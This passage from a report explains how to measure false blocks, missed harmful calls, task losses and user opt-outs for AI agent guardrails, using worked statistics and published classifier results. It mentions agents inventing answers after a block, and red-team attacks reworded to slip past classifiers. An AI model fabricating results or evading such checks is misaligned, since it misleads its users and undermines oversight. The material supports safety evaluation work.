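Suppose the company takes a random sample of tasks from two weeks in shadow mode. The sample has about 4,170 tasks and 50,000 tool calls, of which the guardrail flags 400. Reviewers check all 400 flagged calls and a random 1,000 of the 49,600 that passed, mixed so that they don't know which calls the guardrail flagged. They judge 380 of the flagged calls legitimate and 20 harmful, and they find no harm in the other 1,000.

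The guardrail wrongly blocked 380 of about 49,980 legitimate calls, a false-positive rate of 0.76%. The 95% interval is roughly 0.68% to 0.84% if the errors are independent, and a little wider if they cluster. The false blocks fell in 290 tasks, or 7% of the total. Both rates are within the company's limits.

The audit provides a much less precise estimate of misses. When reviewers find no harm in 1,000 calls, the upper 95% limit on the rate of harm is about three in 1,000. Across all 49,600 passed calls, that is up to about 150 harmful calls. The guardrail caught 20, so its miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 88% (150 of 170).

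Reviewing more calls would narrow that range, but it takes a lot of time. To show that no more than five harmful calls got through, which would mean a miss rate of at most 20%, reviewers would have to check about 19,500 passed calls and find no harmful ones. At a minute per call, that takes 325 hours. They can look for misses more efficiently by concentrating on payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, but they would still have to sample the other calls to estimate the overall miss rate.

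Live traffic is therefore good for measuring false blocks but poor for measuring misses. To measure misses, the company has to plant harmful calls in a copy of the agent's environment, where they can do no damage. If the guardrail misses 30 of 200 planted calls, its miss rate is 15%, with a confidence interval of about 11% to 21%. That rate applies only to the kinds of harm the testers thought of. Anthropic gives a similar warning about the 7% miss rate in Apollo Research's tests of auto mode, since those tests used attacks more malicious than anything Anthropic expects Claude to do unprompted.

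### A small randomised group

The next stage is to let the guardrail block calls and measure what happens. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which tests a guardrail based on formally checked rules, shows why shadow mode can't predict the result. Unguarded agents completed 72.7% of the benchmark's tasks. With the guardrail, they completed 70.9% if it explained each refusal and 68.9% if it only refused. Only the loss without explanations was statistically significant. With explanations, the effect ranged from a gain of 4.4 points for one model to a loss of 6.5 for another.

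The effect of a refusal also depends on the software around the agent. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents whose model providers sometimes refused requests on safety grounds. The software retried refused requests only when it used OpenAI's service, while every refusal from Anthropic ended the run. A team should therefore log whether a block came from its own guardrail or from the provider.

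Suppose the company picks 600 of its 5,000 users at random and gives the guardrail to half of them for a month. Each user runs 20 tasks. The agent completes 80.0% of the 6,000 tasks without the guardrail and 77.5% of the 6,000 with it.

Tasks from the same user tend to resemble one another, so 6,000 tasks contain less information than 6,000 independent ones. A standard correction multiplies the variance of the result by:

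1 + (tasks per user − 1) × correlation between one user's tasks

With a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The 95% interval for the 2.5-point loss is then 0.5 to 4.5 points, just inside the company's limit. Ignoring the correlation would give an interval of 1.0 to 4.0 points, which is too narrow.

*RAW* (2026), a method for measuring how users react when a chatbot refuses a request, also recommends grouping errors by user. It advises accounting for calendar time too, because the overall refusal rate in its data tripled during collection. The company can avoid most of this problem by running both groups in the same month.

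The share of users who switch the guardrail off is also a result to report. If 36 of the 300 guarded users do, the share is 12%, with an interval of about 9% to 16%. Those users should stay in the guarded group for the analysis. They probably had the most false blocks, so dropping them would make the guardrail look less disruptive than it was. If the guardrail catches 85% of harmful calls when it's on, and harmful calls are equally common among all users, having it off for 12% of users reduces the share it stops to about 75%.

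Users of deployed products switch guardrails off often enough to matter. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the product to stop asking about shell commands. A log should record when each user switched the guardrail off and what it had just blocked. It should also record users who move to something stricter, because they may be protecting their riskiest work.

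### Wider release and retesting

After a wider release, a company can watch for trouble without labelling every call. Trębacz and colleagues report that, for auto-review, OpenAI monitors how often Codex requests approval, how often the reviewer approves or refuses, added delay, user overrides and the commands reviewed most often. A sudden change in one of these is a good reason to audit a fresh sample, although none of them is an error rate.

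The company also needs a quick way to undo a change to the guardrail. According to *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), a post on a developer's blog, OpenAI released a new prompt for auto-review on 9 July 2026 and restored the previous version four days later. OpenAI attributed the reversal to "a prompting regression" in its release notes.

Teams should rerun offline tests on the guardrail whenever the model, tools or rules change, and return it to shadow mode after a large change. The monitoring company Datadog automates the offline tests for AI Guard, which checks its agents' prompts, outputs and tool calls. In *Evaluating our AI Guard application to improve quality and control cost*, Mola, Guo and Potts describe a test set of simulated attacks and anonymised traces from Datadog's internal agents, labelled safe or unsafe. Whenever a developer edits a rule, model or prompt, the software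 compares the old and new versions on accuracy, delay and token cost, and the proposed code change includes a link to the results.

In one case, AI Guard flagged a request for maths help because the answer contained Python code. The engineers adjusted the classifier and checked that it still caught as many attacks. Mola and colleagues explain the method well but give no error rates.

The test set should include attacks that the guardrail already catches. When Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. A test on only the old misses would not have shown this regression.

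A guardrail also needs retesting when its traffic changes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes small classifiers that read a model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Classifiers trained on short prompts worked poorly on long ones, where one common design raised too many false alarms. A similar problem could arise if employees start giving an agent longer tasks, even if nobody changes the guardrail.

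### What companies have published from live use

The most detailed shadow-mode figures come from classifiers for chatbots, not agents. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks that seek help with dangerous weapons. On 5,000 randomly sampled conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations) and increased the computing needed by 23.7%.

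Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran a newer version in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It flagged 0.05% of queries. A first stage that uses little compute sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage that uses more. To look for misses, the company hired attackers, who spent about 1,736 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness.

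The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% probably overstates the improvement. In the newer paper's comparison, the earlier kind of system refused 0.073% of live queries and an intermediate version refused 0.036%. The final version refused slightly more than the intermediate one but needed about an eighth of the computing. Cunningham and colleagues don't separate correct flags from false ones in these rates, but even if every flag were false, the final version's false-positive rate would be only about 0.05% per query.

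An unlabelled rate is much harder to interpret when it's high. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's product site, reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the business software company Gusto since mid-May included an auto mode denial. The article presents this as evidence that the classifier does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks, but it doesn't report how many of the denials were correct. At the 0.4% false-positive rate that Anthropic published in March, a session with 26 checked calls would have a 10% chance of at least one false block. Anywhere from almost none to nearly all of Gusto's denials could therefore have been mistakes.

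Most of the article's other evidence is customer testimony. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. Garner Health has given Claude Code to all 550 employees, and its platform engineering manager credits auto mode with making a standard development process possible. Anthropic chose which customers to feature, so companies that tried auto mode and dropped it would be unlikely to appear.

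The customers also keep some of their riskiest work out of auto mode. One Gusto engineer checks every call by hand when working on production infrastructure. The Nuro engineer returns to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code, and Garner's manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These precautions are sensible, but because of them, even a complete record of auto mode sessions would understate the damage auto mode might do if people used it for everything.

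Other reports leave out details to protect commercial secrets. *SIRF* (2026), about a system that controls risky online content, withholds traffic volumes, exact thresholds and confidence intervals from its live results. The paper states that these results support the claim that the system works but don't measure the size of its effect. Customers could reasonably ask a vendor for the missing figures under a confidentiality agreement.

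### A one-page reporting form

Reporting the results on a short form makes missing figures easy to notice. The example below uses the invented company's results. Each cost needs a unit and, where the company can calculate one, a 95% interval (or an upper limit if the count is zero).

*Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) gives an upper limit of 0.038% on the false positive rate, based on a test with no false positives in 10,000 samples. The samples came from templates, so the limit doesn't apply to live traffic. The form should also state where the data came from.

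| What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Setting | Office agent with 30 tools and 12 calls per task; 100,000 tasks a month; one task in five context-dependent; model and guardrail versions listed |
| Baseline | Same agent without the guardrail, in the same month; users assigned at random |
| Lost tasks | 2.5 percentage points, from 80.0% to 77.5% (interval 0.5 to 4.5); 300 users and 6,000 tasks in each group |
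| False blocks | 0.76% of legitimate calls (0.68% to 0.84%) and 7% of tasks; audited in shadow mode |
| Delay | Average of 8 seconds per task (6 to 10); 95th percentile 31 seconds |
| Computing | 5 cents per task (4 to 6), including retries |
| Human attention | 2 blocked calls per 100 tasks reach a person, at about one minute each |
| Upkeep | 20 hours a month; one month of time records, so no interval |
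| ASR and attack method | 20% without the guardrail (16% to 25%), 5% with it (3% to 8%); 300 attack cases each; testers knew the rules and could reword each attack ten times |
| Missed harmful calls | 30 of 200 planted calls, or 15% (11% to 21%); live audit too small to give a useful rate |
| Behaviour after a block | Of 100 false blocks reviewed, the agent found a permitted route after 78, asked the user after 12, gave up after 7 and invented an answer after 3 |
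| Users who switched it off | 36 of 300, or 12% (9% to 16%), within a month |
| Assumptions behind the money figures | $4 per failed task; $40 per employee hour, including waiting; $100 per engineer hour; $5,000 per successful attack |
| Break-even attack rate | 3.6 attacks per 10,000 tasks; 2.6 to 4.7 across the interval for lost tasks |
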